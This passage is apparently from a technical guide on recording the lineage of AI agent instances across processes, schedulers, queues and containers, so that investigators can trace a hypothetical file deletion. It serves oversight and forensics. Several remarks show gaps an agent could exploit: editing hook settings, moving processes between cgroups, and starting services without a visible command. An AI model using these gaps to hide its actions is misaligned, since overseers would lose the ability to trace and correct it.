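| System-call auditing | Calls and their results on a standard kernel | Activity that the rules leave out | An administrator, who can also lock the rules until a restart | Rules need updates as new system calls appear |
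| eBPF probes, as in Agent-Warden | Flexible monitoring without a custom kernel | Operations that have no probe | Anyone with the privileges to manage eBPF programs | Tests on each kernel version, since internal functions change |
| Windows event tracing | Process, file and network events on Windows | Application events from a compromised process | An administrator | Microsoft maintains the system, but event formats can change |
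| Harness hooks | Spawns, forks, tool calls and inherited context | The effects of a command after it starts | Anyone who can edit the settings, possibly including the agent | Separate work for each harness |
| Application traces | Following a request through several services | A complete record, unless sampling is off | The developer or whoever runs the trace collector | Field names are still changing |

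For the deleted customer file, the table below assumes that each recorder runs on both machines. It also assumes that CamFlow runs in whole-system mode with no filters, and that the audit rules cover process creation and deletion.

| Event | CamFlow | System-call audit | Agent-Warden | Harness log | OpenTelemetry trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4120 starts and runs A0 | Process only | Process only | Process only | A0 and its process | Span for A0 |
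| A0 spawns A1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full derivation event | Agent span |
| A0 forks A2 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full derivation event, with the branch point | Agent span, same type as A1's |
| A2's shell command queues a job | Child of 4120, with its file and network activity | Child of 4120 | Child of 4120, with any regular files it wrote | The command, `i-e417` and the child's PID | Tool span under A2 |
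| The job starts A3 | New process with a local parent, and perhaps matching packets | New process with a local parent | New process, with no link to the first machine | A3, and A2 as creator if the job contains `i-e417` | Linked to A2 only if the job carries the trace IDs |
| A3 deletes the file | The deletion request and A3's process | The deletion and its result | Nothing | The tool call and `i-03da` | Tool span, perhaps without the file name |

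A2's shell command appears in every column, unlike the spawn and the fork before it. It connects the harness's record of A2 to the operating system's record of the job, though its process lasted only 40 milliseconds.

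## Recording instances that exit quickly

A2's shell command ran for only 40 milliseconds, so a recorder could easily miss it. Some recorders take snapshots, which list everything running at one moment and miss most short-lived processes. Others collect an event stream, which logs each start and exit but can lose records when the machine is busy.

### The chance that a snapshot catches a process

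A query of running processes only occasionally catches a brief one. The documentation for osquery, a tool that presents a machine's state as database tables, calls querying the current state "lossy". It slightly overstates the problem by saying that such a query cannot include a process as brief as `ps`, which lists processes and exits.

Suppose a recorder takes a snapshot every *T* seconds, and a process starts at a random time and runs for *L* seconds. If *L* is at least *T*, a snapshot is certain to catch it. Otherwise, the next snapshot has to come within *L* seconds of the start, and the chance of that is

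*L* / *T*.

With one snapshot per second, the chance of catching a 40-millisecond command is 0.04 / 1, or 4 percent. If *n* such commands start at independent times, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *L*/*T*)^*n*.

For 50 commands, the chance that the snapshots miss all of them is 0.96^50, or about 13 percent. On average, the snapshots would catch two of the 50. If the commands ran back to back, they would take two seconds in total, so the recorder would almost certainly catch exactly two.

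Elastic suggests a one-second interval for processes in Auditbeat, its data collector, and warns that longer intervals miss more of them. The default is 60 seconds in Velociraptor's *Windows.Events.TrackProcessesBasic*, a snapshot-only tracker for Windows. The table applies both intervals to some illustrative lifetimes:

| What runs | Lifetime | Chance with a snapshot every second | Chance with a snapshot every minute |
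|---|---|---|---|
| A shell command | 40 ms | 4% | 0.07% |
| A temporary instance that writes a compaction summary | 5 s | 100% | 8% |
| A subagent that answers one question | 20 s | 100% | 33% |
| A subagent that fixes a bug | 10 min | 100% | 100% |

Agent instances usually run longer than shell commands, so snapshots record more of them. But a snapshot taken halfway through an instance's run contains only the first half of its history.

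Event-based recorders can have the same weakness if they look up some details after the event. In the forum thread *Parent process sometimes missing*, an Auditbeat user found events with no information about the parent process, often for scheduled jobs. The parent had probably exited before Auditbeat looked it up. A recorder should therefore copy the parent's details into the start record immediately.

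### How event streams lose records

An event stream needs a buffer, an area of memory that holds records until a logging program stores them. If events arrive faster than the program can store them, the buffer fills up, and the recorder has to either drop records or pause the programs that generate them.

Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) explains that an eBPF probe cannot make the program that triggers it wait, so an overloaded recorder misses events. Later stages can lose records too. By default, osquery keeps 1,000 events before it starts discarding them, which is five seconds' worth at the 200 process starts per second used earlier.

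In *eAudit* (2024), Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured how many records several recorders lose, using two simple benchmarks on a two-core laptop processor. Postmark simulates a mail server by handling many small files, and a shell script repeatedly starts `/bin/echo`, a tiny program that prints text and exits. The researchers knew how many system calls each benchmark would make, so they could count the missing records. They then added pauses to find how slowly each benchmark had to run before a recorder could keep up.

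| Recorder | Loss on the file benchmark at full speed | Slowdown needed to capture everything |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | About 66% of file creations and deletions | About 8 times for the script and 16 times for the file benchmark |
| ProvBPF, an eBPF relative of CamFlow | About 98% of file creations and deletions | Still losing records at around 100 times |
| Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool | Some events | About 3 times |
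| auditd, which stores Linux audit records | None | About 5 times for the script and 8 times for the file benchmark, imposed by auditd itself |

CamFlow and ProvBPF ran in a virtual machine, which may have slowed them, so their exact loss rates might not apply to other machines. But both benchmarks used only one thread, and a server running several agents could easily generate more events than they did.

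### eAudit's two-level buffer

Sekar and colleagues also built their own eBPF recorder, eAudit. It reduces the cost of moving records out of the kernel by handling them in batches:

1. A probe writes each record to a small cache reserved for one processor core. Cores don't have to coordinate, because each has its own cache.
2. When a cache holds 100 records, eAudit copies them as one message to a large buffer that all the cores share.
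3. After every eight messages, eAudit wakes the logging program, which writes the waiting messages to storage.

On a 12-core machine, adding a message to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the logging program took about 2.9. Doing both for every record would cost 3.7 microseconds per record, which limits the recorder to roughly 270,000 records per second. With batching, the cost per record is

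0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds.

eAudit's records are also small, averaging 17 bytes on the file benchmark, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd. Batching does keep records in memory for longer, which lengthens the tamper window, so by default eAudit sends program starts and other critical events to the logging program immediately.

In the team's tests, eAudit lost up to 60 percent of events without the per-core caches. With a cache size of 18 or more, it lost none on the four benchmarks used for tuning. With the default settings, it lost none on any of the seven benchmarks, even at about 17 million system calls per second. Sysdig's worst loss on the same machine was over 95 percent.

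This result depends on the logging program getting enough processor time. Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025), in *Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler*, tested eAudit with several schedulers, the kernel components that decide which program runs next. In a test that searched many directories at once, eAudit lost no events under Linux's default scheduler but lost about 15 percent under LAVD, which is designed for games and other uses that need quick responses.

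### Why low overhead can mislead

The eAudit paper reports an overhead of 4.5 percent, which is the recorder's processor time as a share of the benchmark's, averaged over the file benchmark and the script. The increase in running time is more useful to anyone planning to install eAudit. It averaged about 18 percent across all seven benchmarks, or 5.8 percent without the three that the team chose to push system-call rates to their limit. Two of those three run `find` and `tar`, ordinary commands that coding agents also use, although the tests ran them much more intensively.

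A recorder that drops events can appear to have low overhead, because a dropped record takes almost no work to process. When Sekar and colleagues ran the file benchmark at full speed, CamFlow slowed it by roughly as much as its developers had reported, but it was dropping most of the events. Its overhead in processor time was 50 percent at full speed, and 362 percent when the team slowed the benchmark until CamFlow lost less than 10 percent of events. The two measurements came from different machines, so part of the gap may be due to hardware.

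Any overhead figure should therefore come with the loss rate from the same run. The low overhead figures for CamFlow in the previous section had no loss rate, so they are weak evidence that it can record a busy server with little overhead.

### Processes that started before the recorder

An event stream also has no start record for anything that was already running when recording began. In *Minding the Gap* (2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar found that eAudit couldn't identify 75 of the 190 processes in one test, mostly for this reason. Their system, Improv, looks up such processes in `/proc`, where Linux publishes information about running processes. Improv identified all 75. Across three other benchmarks, adding these lookups and related repairs raised the recorder's average processor overhead from 3.1 to 5.5 percent.

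Improv's lookups work only while the process or file still exists. In a file-search test, Improv failed to identify 5 short-lived objects out of about 376,000. If a process has already exited, Improv stores a placeholder with its process ID and doesn't infer which program it ran.

Improv also corrects the order of events. Timestamps can give the wrong order because clocks on different processor cores can differ by a hundred nanoseconds or more, so Improv numbers every system call from one shared counter. A new process can still act before the record of its creation is complete, as ProvMark found with SPADE, so Improv waits for the parent's record of the creation before adding the child to the graph. In the first test, 1,560 of 52,000 events were out of order, and Improv reordered them all.

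### How CleverAgents lost its subagent histories

The CleverAgents project uses OpenCode, a coding agent whose server stores a session for each subagent. A separate program, the dispatcher, starts the agent runs. CleverThis' *feat(auto-agents): archive entire task-tool subagent tree before DELETE root*, a code change from May 2026, explains how the project lost subagents' histories. At the end of each run, the dispatcher saved the main session and then deleted it, after which the subagents' histories were no longer available.

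To analyze a run, the developers had only two snapshots of its subagents, both taken while the run was in progress. They called this method unreliable because it captured only subagents active at the time.

The dispatcher now waits until the run ends, lists all the sessions, follows the parent links down from the main one, and saves each subagent's messages before deleting the main session. This is still a snapshot, but a much better one, because OpenCode keeps finished sessions until the deletion. Even a subagent that ran for two seconds should appear.

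Runs can still leave incomplete traces, although CleverThis says every run now leaves a complete one. If the dispatcher can't fetch a subagent's messages, it logs a warning, skips that subagent and deletes the main session anyway. One of the project's tests checks for this behavior. If the operating system kills the dispatcher partway through a run, the saving step doesn't run. The new files also give every subagent the status "subagent", so an investigator has to work out from the messages whether it finished, failed or timed out.

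### What the harness should record

A harness can avoid most of these losses with five kinds of data:

1. **A start record.** The derivation event, stored before the first model call, already serves as one, so even an instance that crashes immediately leaves a trace.
2. **An exit record with a reason.** Possible reasons include finished, failed, timed out, stopped by a user and stopped by the parent. The record closes only the current segment of the instance, which someone may later resume.
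3. **A sequence number on every record.** The harness should assign the number when the event happens, before the record enters a buffer. If it numbers only the records that get through, a lost record leaves no gap.
4. **A loss counter.** Each stage that can drop records should count them. Trail of Bits also suggests inserting an error record in the stream where data is missing.
5. **A periodic snapshot.** The harness lists its live instances, along with the latest sequence number it has issued. Without that number, nobody could tell that the last few records were missing.

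Velociraptor's *Windows.Events.TrackProcessesETW* collects process start and exit events from Windows and compares them with a full process list every 60 seconds. It keeps records of exited processes in a memory cache with a default limit of 10,000 entries. At 200 starts per second, the cache would hold less than a minute of history, so an investigator who arrives the next day needs the copy that the tracker can optionally send to a server.

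For agents, each comparison can turn up two kinds of mismatch. If an instance appears in the snapshot but has no start record, the harness should add one marked "found by snapshot", with an unknown start time. If an instance has a start record but no exit record and isn't in the snapshot, the harness should record that it ended for an unknown reason between the last two snapshots. The second mismatch will occur whenever process 4120 crashes, and whatever restarts the harness will have to write its instances' exit records, because the crashed harness can't.

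Suppose the harness in process 4120 loses one record:

| Number | Record |
|---|---|
| 211 | A2 starts, forked from A0 at message 14 |
| 212 | A2 requests a shell command |
| 213 | Missing |
| 214 | A2 exits: finished |
| 215 | Snapshot: A0 and A1 are live, latest number 215, one record lost |

The missing record, number 213, probably held the shell command's PID and result, but it could also have recorded the start of another instance that finished before the snapshot. The investigator might be able to tell which by looking for the command's process in the endpoint log. Without sequence numbers and a loss counter, the four surviving records would look like a complete history.

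### Slowing agents down or dropping records

Backpressure means making programs wait while a recorder catches up. Linux's audit system uses it by default, which is probably why auditd lost nothing in the eAudit study and slowed the benchmarks so much. According to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, the kernel queues up to 64 records by default. When the queue is full, the kernel can wait up to 60 seconds for space. If it still can't queue a record, it follows a setting chosen by the administrator. Grubb's *audit_set_failure(3)* lists three options: skip the record silently, send it to the kernel's message log, or halt the machine so that nobody can use it without auditing.

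The kernel also counts lost records, and administrators should check this counter even if they see no warnings. In a 2017 mailing-list post, *Lost events during boot*, a user reported that the counter showed 73 lost events but the system log had no message about them. The system had recorded only 644 events during that boot, far below the queue limit of 8,192 that the user had requested.

Mao and colleagues instead applied backpressure through a scheduler called Aegis, which puts programs that generate many events into queues with a minimum wait between turns. A small neural network chooses the queue, using each program's recent behavior and the free space in the recorder's buffer. Aegis prevented all event loss in eight benchmarks with both Sysdig and eAudit. With Sysdig, the two benchmarks that generated the most events took 49 percent longer on average than under the default scheduler.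 The default scheduler was faster partly because Sysdig failed to record 39 percent of events in one of these benchmarks and 6 percent in the other.

Waiting for records to be saved slows an agent harness much less. Suppose an instance makes a tool call every five seconds, each call produces three records, and saving a record to disk takes 5 milliseconds. The instance would wait 15 milliseconds in every five seconds, a slowdown of 0.3 percent. Because the slowdown is so small, a harness should never drop start records, exit records or tool calls. But one agent compiling a large program can generate millions of kernel events, so it is reasonable to batch those records and, under extreme load, to drop records of file reads before records of process starts, as long as the recorder counts what it drops.

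Deciding what to do when storage fails completely is harder. If every agent waits for a log server that is down, a logging fault stops them all, and anyone who can fill the log disk can do the same. A harness can reduce this risk by saving records to a local disk first and copying them to the server later. If the local disk fails too, the harness should refuse to start new instances or run commands that change anything, but let agents keep reading and answering questions. A company whose agents run an essential service may reasonably choose to keep them running without records, but it should still log when the gap began and ended.

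## Keeping the parent link through background jobs, services and schedulers

A2's shell command had finished before A3 started, so no running process connected the two. Ordinary programs can lose the link to their parents in similar ways. A process can outlive the one that created it, and a program can have a service start another program. In both cases, the operating system may list a parent that had no part in the decision to run the program.

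### Processes that outlive their parents

A daemon is a program that runs in the background without a terminal, such as a web server. Traditional Unix daemons detach themselves on purpose, which is called daemonization. The Linux manual page *daemon(7)* lists 15 steps, of which these matter for the process tree:

1. The launcher forks a child.
2. The child calls setsid, which starts a new session with no terminal.
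3. The child forks again. The second child is the daemon, and the extra fork ensures that it can never acquire a terminal.
4. The first child exits, and the kernel gives the daemon a new parent. Traditionally this is init, the first process on the machine, which has PID 1.
5. The launcher exits once the daemon is ready.

Suppose an agent harness, process 700, runs a shell command that starts a file watcher this way:

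```
While the watcher starts        Once it is running

init (1)                        init (1)
└ harness (700)                 ├ harness (700)
  └ shell (710)                 └ watcher (713)
    └ launcher (711)
      └ first child (712)
        └ watcher (713)
```

Since Linux 3.4, a process can mark itself as a "subreaper". According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, when a process is orphaned, its nearest living ancestor with that mark becomes its new parent instead of PID 1. If the orphan then looks up its parent's PID, the kernel returns the subreaper's. The subreaper also receives a signal when the orphan exits, so it can restart a failed daemon.

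If a harness made itself a subreaper, the watcher would become a child of process 700, and an investigator could trace it to the right harness. But the watcher would look as if the harness had started it directly, and the parent link would not show which instance in process 700 had asked for it.

A log of process starts still has the original chain, because the start record for 713 lists 712 as its parent. Later records can list a different parent. Linux audit records include the parent's PID with every system call, as the sample in Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* shows, so the watcher would have parent 712 in its first records and parent 1 in the rest. Similarly, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden's exit-time links can name a subreaper instead of the original spawner. An analyst should identify the creator only from the process's creation record. If the recorder missed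 process 712, which may exist for less than a millisecond, even that record lists a parent PID that has no entry.

### Work that a service starts on request

When a service starts the program, the requester is never the parent, so even a perfect log of process starts lacks the link.

On Linux, a user can run a command through systemd with `systemd-run`. According to *systemd-run(1)*, the command by default has the service manager as its parent and runs in a "clean and detached execution environment". It therefore doesn't inherit the environment variable suggested earlier for passing A2's identifier, and the caller has to copy the variable across with `--setenv`. With `--scope`, the command inherits the caller's environment and has `systemd-run` as its parent, although systemd still manages it.

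Schedulers work similarly. Cron, the traditional Unix scheduler, runs commands at the times listed in a table that users edit with `crontab`. Windows has Task Scheduler, and administrators can also start programs on other Windows machines through the Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) service.

| Method | Process tree at the request | Process tree when the work runs |
|---|---|---|
| `systemd-run` | harness → shell → systemd-run | service manager → command |
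| `systemd-run --scope` | harness → shell → systemd-run | harness → shell → systemd-run → command |
| cron | harness → shell → crontab | cron daemon → job's shell → command |
| Windows Task Scheduler | harness → shell → scheduling tool | Task Scheduler's service process → command |
| WMI on another machine | harness → shell → WMI client | WMI's host process on the other machine → command |

Systemd can start a service without a visible request when traffic reaches a port, a file appears in a directory, someone plugs in a device or a timer expires. In an example from *daemon(7)*, a print server might start because of network traffic, a newly connected printer or a file in the print queue. The process tree looks the same in all three cases. An agent could start a service by saving a file in a watched directory, without running any command that mentions the service.

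A service started by one client's request may later serve many other clients. The first request caused the process to exist, but each later request caused only the work done in response to it. The record should therefore link each request to the work it caused, not just to the process.

### Creator, supervisor and requester

These cases require a record with separate entries for three facts that a parent PID can mix up:

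- **Creator.** The recorder writes this once, when the process or instance begins, and never changes it.
- **Supervisor.** This is a list, with a time for each entry. When another process or instance takes over, the recorder adds an entry and keeps the old ones.
- **Requested by.** Whenever a service does the starting, the recorder adds an edge from the new process or instance to the request, and the request identifies who made it.

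The watcher's creator is always 712. Its supervisor is 712 at first and PID 1 afterwards, and it has no "requested by" edge because no service started it. By default, a command run through `systemd-run` has the service manager as both its creator and its supervisor. Its "requested by" edge leads to the `systemd-run` process and from there to the shell and the harness. An investigator working backwards should follow the "requested by" edge where there is one, because the creator link leads only to the service manager.

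When agent instance A2 requests A3 through a job queue, A2 is A3's creator, even though a queue worker may have created the process that hosts A3. The "requested by" edge is the evidence for recording A2 as the creator. If that edge is missing, the harness should record the creator as "unknown" rather than name the worker.

Some systems also let a program name a different process as the parent of a process it creates, so the declared parent is not evidence of what created it.

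### Labels that survive a change of parent

Linux's audit system gives processes two numbers that don't depend on the parent process ID. The login user ID identifies the account that someone logged in with, and every process inherits it, even after the user switches accounts. The session ID separates one login from another. In *adding session id information to audit records in RHEL5*, Paris (2007) explained that it was needed because, if root logged in twice at the same time, it was hard to tell which records belonged to which login. The kernel assigns a new session ID whenever a program sets the login user ID, and a design note in Red Hat's *audit functionality to trace session-level user activity* (2007) specifies that child processes always inherit the session ID.

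If someone starts the harness from a terminal, the watcher's records will contain that session number even after the watcher's parent changes to PID 1. The number links the watcher to a login, which the current process tree doesn't show. It doesn't identify a particular instance, because all the instances in process 700 share the session.

Schedulers can break this link too. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* lists cron's daemon among the programs that should set the login user ID for the sessions they open. Under the rule Paris described, this implies that a cron job gets a new session number instead of keeping the one from the session that scheduled it, so the log would show the right account but wouldn't link the job to that session.

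A harness that runs as a system service, as process 4120 may well do, usually has no login user ID, so the audit log contains 4294967295, which means "not set". The kernel lets a process set its own login user ID without special privileges if no program has set it yet. The harness could therefore set the ID in each new tool process just before running the command, which would give every command its own session number. It could then log that number next to the instance's identifier, and a daemon would keep the number after losing its parent. The login user ID isn't intended for this, and setting it this way could confuse analysts who expect a human login, so a company would need to test and document the method carefully.

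**Control groups.** A control group, or cgroup, is a named set of processes that the kernel manages together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that a new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at that moment. Daemonizing the process doesn't change its group. LWN's *systemd for Administrators, Part II* (2010) quotes Poettering as saying that a service can't escape its group, however often it forks or renames itself. A harness could create one group per agent instance and start the instance's tool processes in it, so that the watcher would keep its label.

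The guarantee has limits, because Poettering was describing groups that systemd controls. An administrator can also hand part of the hierarchy to an ordinary user, whose processes can then move freely within it. If the agent's commands run under the same account as the harness, one of them could move itself from A2's group to A1's. Moving a process also leaves its existing children in the old group. Because membership can change, the record should list it with the supervisor, and the harness should log the starting group separately. That group may no longer exist later, since anyone with the right access can delete a group that has no running processes.

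A cgroup also can't separate the instances inside process 4120, because all threads of a process normally belong to the same cgroup. When a service starts a program for a requester, the program goes into the service's cgroup instead of the requester's. `systemd-run` has a partial remedy, `--slice-inherit`, which puts the new service in the caller's branch of the cgroup hierarchy. If each instance had its own branch, work started with this option would stay in that branch. The agent's command would have to include the option, so the harness would probably need to supply its own version of `systemd-run` that adds it.

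### Linking a submission to its execution

Labels are less useful than a direct record of the request. For a delayed command, `systemd-run` creates two units (systemd's term for the things it manages) with matching names, so `run-71.timer` starts `run-71.service`. By default, systemd unloads a unit as soon as it finishes successfully, so by the next day the journal may be the only record of the match. A harness could include the instance's identifier in the name with the `--unit` option.

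When someone creates a scheduled task, Windows can log event 4698, which records the account that requested it. Since version 1903 of Windows 10, the event has also included the requesting process's PID, its parent's PID and a "start key". The key in Microsoft's sample is 5066549580796854, which equals 18 × 2⁴⁸ + 5,046. The 18 appears to be a boot number and the 5,046 a process number. If so, the key would identify the requesting process even after Windows reused its PID.

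A second Windows log records when tasks run, and an analyst can use the task's name to match a run to the task's creation. But Windows turns on neither log by default (Correia, 2026, *Windows Task Scheduler event IDs*). The analyst should also look for updates to the task, because someone may have changed its command before the run.

When a scheduled task is created from another machine, the local record may not identify the requesting process. Elastic's detection rule *Remote Scheduled Task Creation via RPC* treats a requesting PID of 0 as one sign of a remote request. Investigators then have to identify the requester from the other machine's records.

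Requests can also pass through a queue inside a single program. The provenance system *TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) divides a long-running program into execution units, usually one for each pass through its main loop. It analyzes the program's code to find data that several threads share, then adds instructions that log when one unit uses data from another. If one unit queues a task and another takes it off the queue, TRACE records a link between them, much like a "requested by" edge.

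TRACE at first logged every shared read and write, and its changes to Firefox increased running time by an average of 452 percent on three browser benchmarks. The team later had the modified program work out the links itself and log only those, which helped cut the increase to 18 percent. This approach works when both units are in a program that the team can modify. A queue on another server needs a simpler method, in which the sender and receiver both log the same job number.

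### Background and delayed agents

Agents have their own versions of these problems. The table shows how the rule applies when a harness or service starts, resumes or takes over an instance:

| Situation | What a process log suggests | What the lineage record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Background subagent | No new process, or a child of the harness | The instance that started it, and a new supervisor entry whenever another session takes over |
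| Message queue | The queue worker started it | The instance that queued the job as creator, and an edge to the job number |
| Scheduled run | The scheduler started it | The schedule as creator, with edges to whoever wrote and last edited it |
| Webhook | A web server started it | An edge to the message received and the event behind it |
| Resumed session | The shell of the person who resumed it | The original creator, and a new segment that names the person |
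| Parent finishes first | Whatever process is still running | The same creator as before, marked as finished |

A harness has to record a subagent's supervisor separately from its creator. For example, Claude Code's `/branch` command redirects background subagents' output to the copied conversation. A harness with a single parent field would either send that output to the wrong place or lose the record of what created the subagents.

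Deleting a finished parent's record causes trouble, as with CleverAgents' main sessions. The harness should keep a finished instance's entry for at least as long as any entry that refers to it. If A0 collects a report from one of A2's children because A2 has finished, A0 can become that child's supervisor, but A2 remains its creator.

Lineage records should distinguish between versions of a schedule. Suppose an employee sets up a nightly agent run and A2 later changes its task text. The next run is a new instance, and its record should refer to the edited version of the schedule and name A2 as the editor. It should also name the employee, since the run would not have existed without the original schedule.

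A webhook is a message that one web service sends another when something happens. For example, a code-hosting site might notify a company's server about a new bug report, and the server might start an agent to fix the bug. If A2 filed that report, the site may show only a bot account that many instances share. But the report's number should appear in both the result of A2's tool call and the webhook message, so if the harness and the server both keep it, an investigator can link the new agent to A2.

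### Repairing the record for A3

A2's job needs the same kind of shared number. Suppose the queue numbers the job `j-881`. A repaired record needs five steps:

1. The harness logs A2's tool call with `i-e417` and the shell's PID.
2. The program that submits the job reads `i-e417` from its environment and adds it to the job.
3. The queue assigns the number `j-881`, logs it with the identifier and the time, and returns it to A2's command.
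4. The queue worker passes both values to the harness in the container.
5. That harness issues `i-03da` for A3 and saves the derivation event before the first model call.

Here is A3's entry with and without these steps:

| Field | Broken record | Repaired record |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of A3's process | Container software | Container software |
| Creator of A3 | Queue worker | `i-e417` |
| Supervisor | Not stored | Queue worker, from 10:03:10 |
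| Requested by | Not stored | `j-881`, submitted at 10:02:44 |
| Matching evidence on the first machine | None | A2's tool call, whose result contains `j-881` |

The broken record still names a creator, the queue worker, so it could easily pass for complete. An investigator would trace the queue worker back to the service manager that started it, perhaps weeks earlier, and find nothing about A2.

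The last row of the table can be used to check the repaired record. A command can change its own environment variables, so the `i-e417` in the job is unverified. But the first harness separately logged the output of A2's command, including the job number. If `j-881` appears there, the two records support each other. If it appears in another instance's output, somebody has to find out why.

Many queues deliver a job again if the worker doesn't confirm in time that it has finished. Suppose A3 deletes the customer file and crashes before confirming. A second instance then receives `j-881`, finds no file and reports that there was nothing to do. Each instance needs its own identifier and attempt number, and both need the same "requested by" edge. If the record keeps only the latest attempt, anyone tracing the deletion will find only the second instance, which deleted nothing.

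### One job for several requesters

Some workers save money by combining requests. Suppose the queue worker waits a minute and then gives one instance three cleanup requests, from A2 and two unrelated instances, B1 and C1:

| Request | Requester | Folder to clean up |
|---|---|---|
| `r-1` | A2 | `/customers/north` |
| `r-2` | B1 | `/customers/south` |
| `r-3` | C1 | `/customers/north` |

No single instance caused this run. If the harness names A2 as the creator because its request came first, A2 will appear responsible for deletions that B1 requested. The harness should record the combined job as the creator, with a separate "requested by" edge to each of the three requests. Later versions of TRACE log only the last link between any two units. That is enough to show that the units are connected, but it would lose requests here if the same two units handled several.

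If the missing file was in the south folder, only `r-2` covers it. If it was in the north folder, both `r-1` and `r-3` cover it, and either would have been enough to cause the deletion, so the record should keep both edges. Some queues discard duplicate requests on arrival. They should log the discarded request, or the record will omit C1's part in the deletion.

The harness could also require the model to include a request number in each tool call. The model might give the wrong one, but for file operations the harness can check that the path is inside that request's folder. This check works less well when a request is vague, such as "remove old accounts".

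Starting a separate instance for each request is safer when the work deletes or changes things. Each instance has to load its own context, which takes more compute, but it has only one requester, so its tool calls need no further sorting. Combining requests makes more sense for jobs that only read files and write summaries, where a mistaken link does less harm.

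## Following lineage across containers, sandboxes and machines

The job number `j-881` connects A2's request to A3, but it doesn't identify the process on the second machine that deleted the file. A3's harness ran in a container there, and a process in a container has more than one PID.

### One process, two numbers

Linux containers rely on namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of a system resource, such as the process IDs (PIDs), the file tree or the network addresses. In a new PID namespace, numbering starts again at 1. PID namespaces can be nested, and according to the manual page *pid_namespaces(7)*, a process has one PID in its own namespace and another in each namespace above it. For example, A3's harness might be PID 77 inside its container and PID 48213 on the host, the machine that runs the container.

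A tool on the host can list the processes in the container, but a tool in the container can't list those outside. The parent of the container's first process is always outside, so if that process looks up its parent's PID, the kernel returns 0. The same happens when container software adds a process to a running container, as the command `docker exec` does. If the queue worker started A3's harness this way, a recorder in the container would log PID 77 with parent 0, and the tree would end there. A recorder on the host could log the same process as PID 48213 with its real parent, a helper process of the container software.

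Orphaned processes normally stay inside the container's PID namespace because its PID 1 adopts them. When PID 1 exits, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, so a recorder running there cannot log the exits.

Chen, Irshad and colleagues (2021) found in *CLARION* that Linux's audit log mixes host and container PIDs even when recorded on the host. The log identifies the process making a system call by its host PID, but copies the call's return value unchanged. When a process in a container forks, that value is the child's PID inside the container. In their example, a shell with host PID 2976 forks a child whose PID is 10 inside the container and 3030 on the host. The log shows 2976 creating process 10, and later shows process 3030 running `cat`. An ordinary provenance graph therefore treats 10 and 3030 as unrelated processes and has no path from `cat` back to the shell.

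The team considered several ways to match container PIDs to host PIDs, but the logged parent PID sometimes belonged to the creator's parent instead of the creator, the timestamps were too coarse to guarantee the order of events, and repeatedly reading `/proc` added too much overhead. They chose a kernel module that converts each returned PID to the host's PID, and they store both.

File paths cause the opposite error. If one process reads `/etc/passwd` in a container and another reads `/etc/passwd` on the host, the log gives both files the same path, so the graph merges them. CLARION works out the container's root directory and adds it to the front of the path.

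Chen and colleagues tested CLARION on attacks that exploit three published Docker vulnerabilities. In two of the attacks, the ordinary graph split into disconnected parts, while CLARION's stayed connected. The third involved only one malicious process in the container, so the two graphs had a similar shape. CLARION added less than 5 percent to the overhead of the system it extends.

### Joining the identifiers on the host

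CLARION treats a container as a set of processes that share a PID namespace, on the grounds that container software never lets two containers share one. Docker and Kubernetes both have settings that allow it, however, so a host recorder needs several identifiers:

| Identifier | What it matches | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Host PID, inode number and boot identifier | The host's process log | It doesn't show which container the process was in |
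| PID inside the container | Logs written in the container | Many containers have a PID 77 |
| PID namespace number | Other processes in the container | Containers can share a namespace, and the kernel can reuse the number |
| Control group | The container software's records | A process can move to another group |
| Container ID | Logs from the queue worker or Kubernetes | One container can host several agent instances |
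| Image ID | The files the container started from | Many containers use the same image |

Container names are unreliable identifiers. If a container called `cleanup-worker` crashes, Kubernetes can replace it with a new one under the same name. A search for that name the next day may find a container that didn't exist when A3 ran. The container ID distinguishes the two. However, restarting a Docker container keeps its ID but creates a new PID namespace, so the record also needs the start time of each run.

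If investigators find a faulty instruction file in A3's image, they can use the image ID to search for every other container that started from that image.

Modi, Reyad and colleagues point out in *Querying Container Provenance* that a resource can belong to several namespaces at once. The record of a file on a shared disk therefore needs a list of containers rather than a single container field.

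### Sandboxes with their own kernel

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, but a virtual machine runs its own. gVisor, an open-source sandbox for untrusted code, effectively has its own kernel too. Its central program, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host and handles the sandbox's system calls itself. Some companies already use gVisor for agents. In April 2026, the gVisor project listed a post by Tencent engineers about running large numbers of agent-training sandboxes on it.

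The Sentry keeps its own table of sandboxed processes, which don't appear in the host's process list. When one of them requests its PID, the Sentry looks it up without making a host system call. Other requests do cause host calls, but not always one call per request or of the same kind. For example, a read from a pipe inside the sandbox may appear on the host only as a call that makes a thread wait.

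If A3 had run in gVisor, the host's log would contain the Sentry's process but no entry for the harness. The log might also show the file deletion, but under one of gVisor's own processes. With a virtual machine, the host can log the program that runs the machine, its disk activity and its network traffic, but not the processes inside it.

Something inside the sandbox therefore has to record process starts and exits, parent links, file changes and connections, and send them out before the sandbox disappears. gVisor has a built-in feature that can report every system call, along with events such as a container starting, to a process outside the sandbox (*Runtime Monitoring*). Falco, a security monitoring tool, uses these reports (Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras, 2022). The Sentry sends a message for each call through a local socket, and Falco converts it into the same kind of event that it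 uses for ordinary processes.

According to gVisor's *seccheck* (2025), events for new processes and containers can carry some of the fields that lineage needs, such as the container ID, thread ID and start times. Each message also has a count of dropped messages.

A virtual machine needs a recorder in its own system image. That recorder's log will contain the virtual machine's boot identifier, which the host doesn't normally store. Whatever starts the virtual machine should log this identifier next to the host's name for the machine, or nobody will be able to match the two logs later.

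### TRACE and the two ends of a connection

When one machine contacts another, each records only its own end of the connection. TRACE, the provenance system by Irshad and colleagues, joins the two ends with a shared node. Each machine builds the node from the time the connection began and the addresses and ports at both ends. Because both use the same values, they produce the same node without coordinating, and an analyst can merge the machines' graphs wherever the nodes match. Linux's audit log left out the local address and port, so the team wrote a kernel module to add them.

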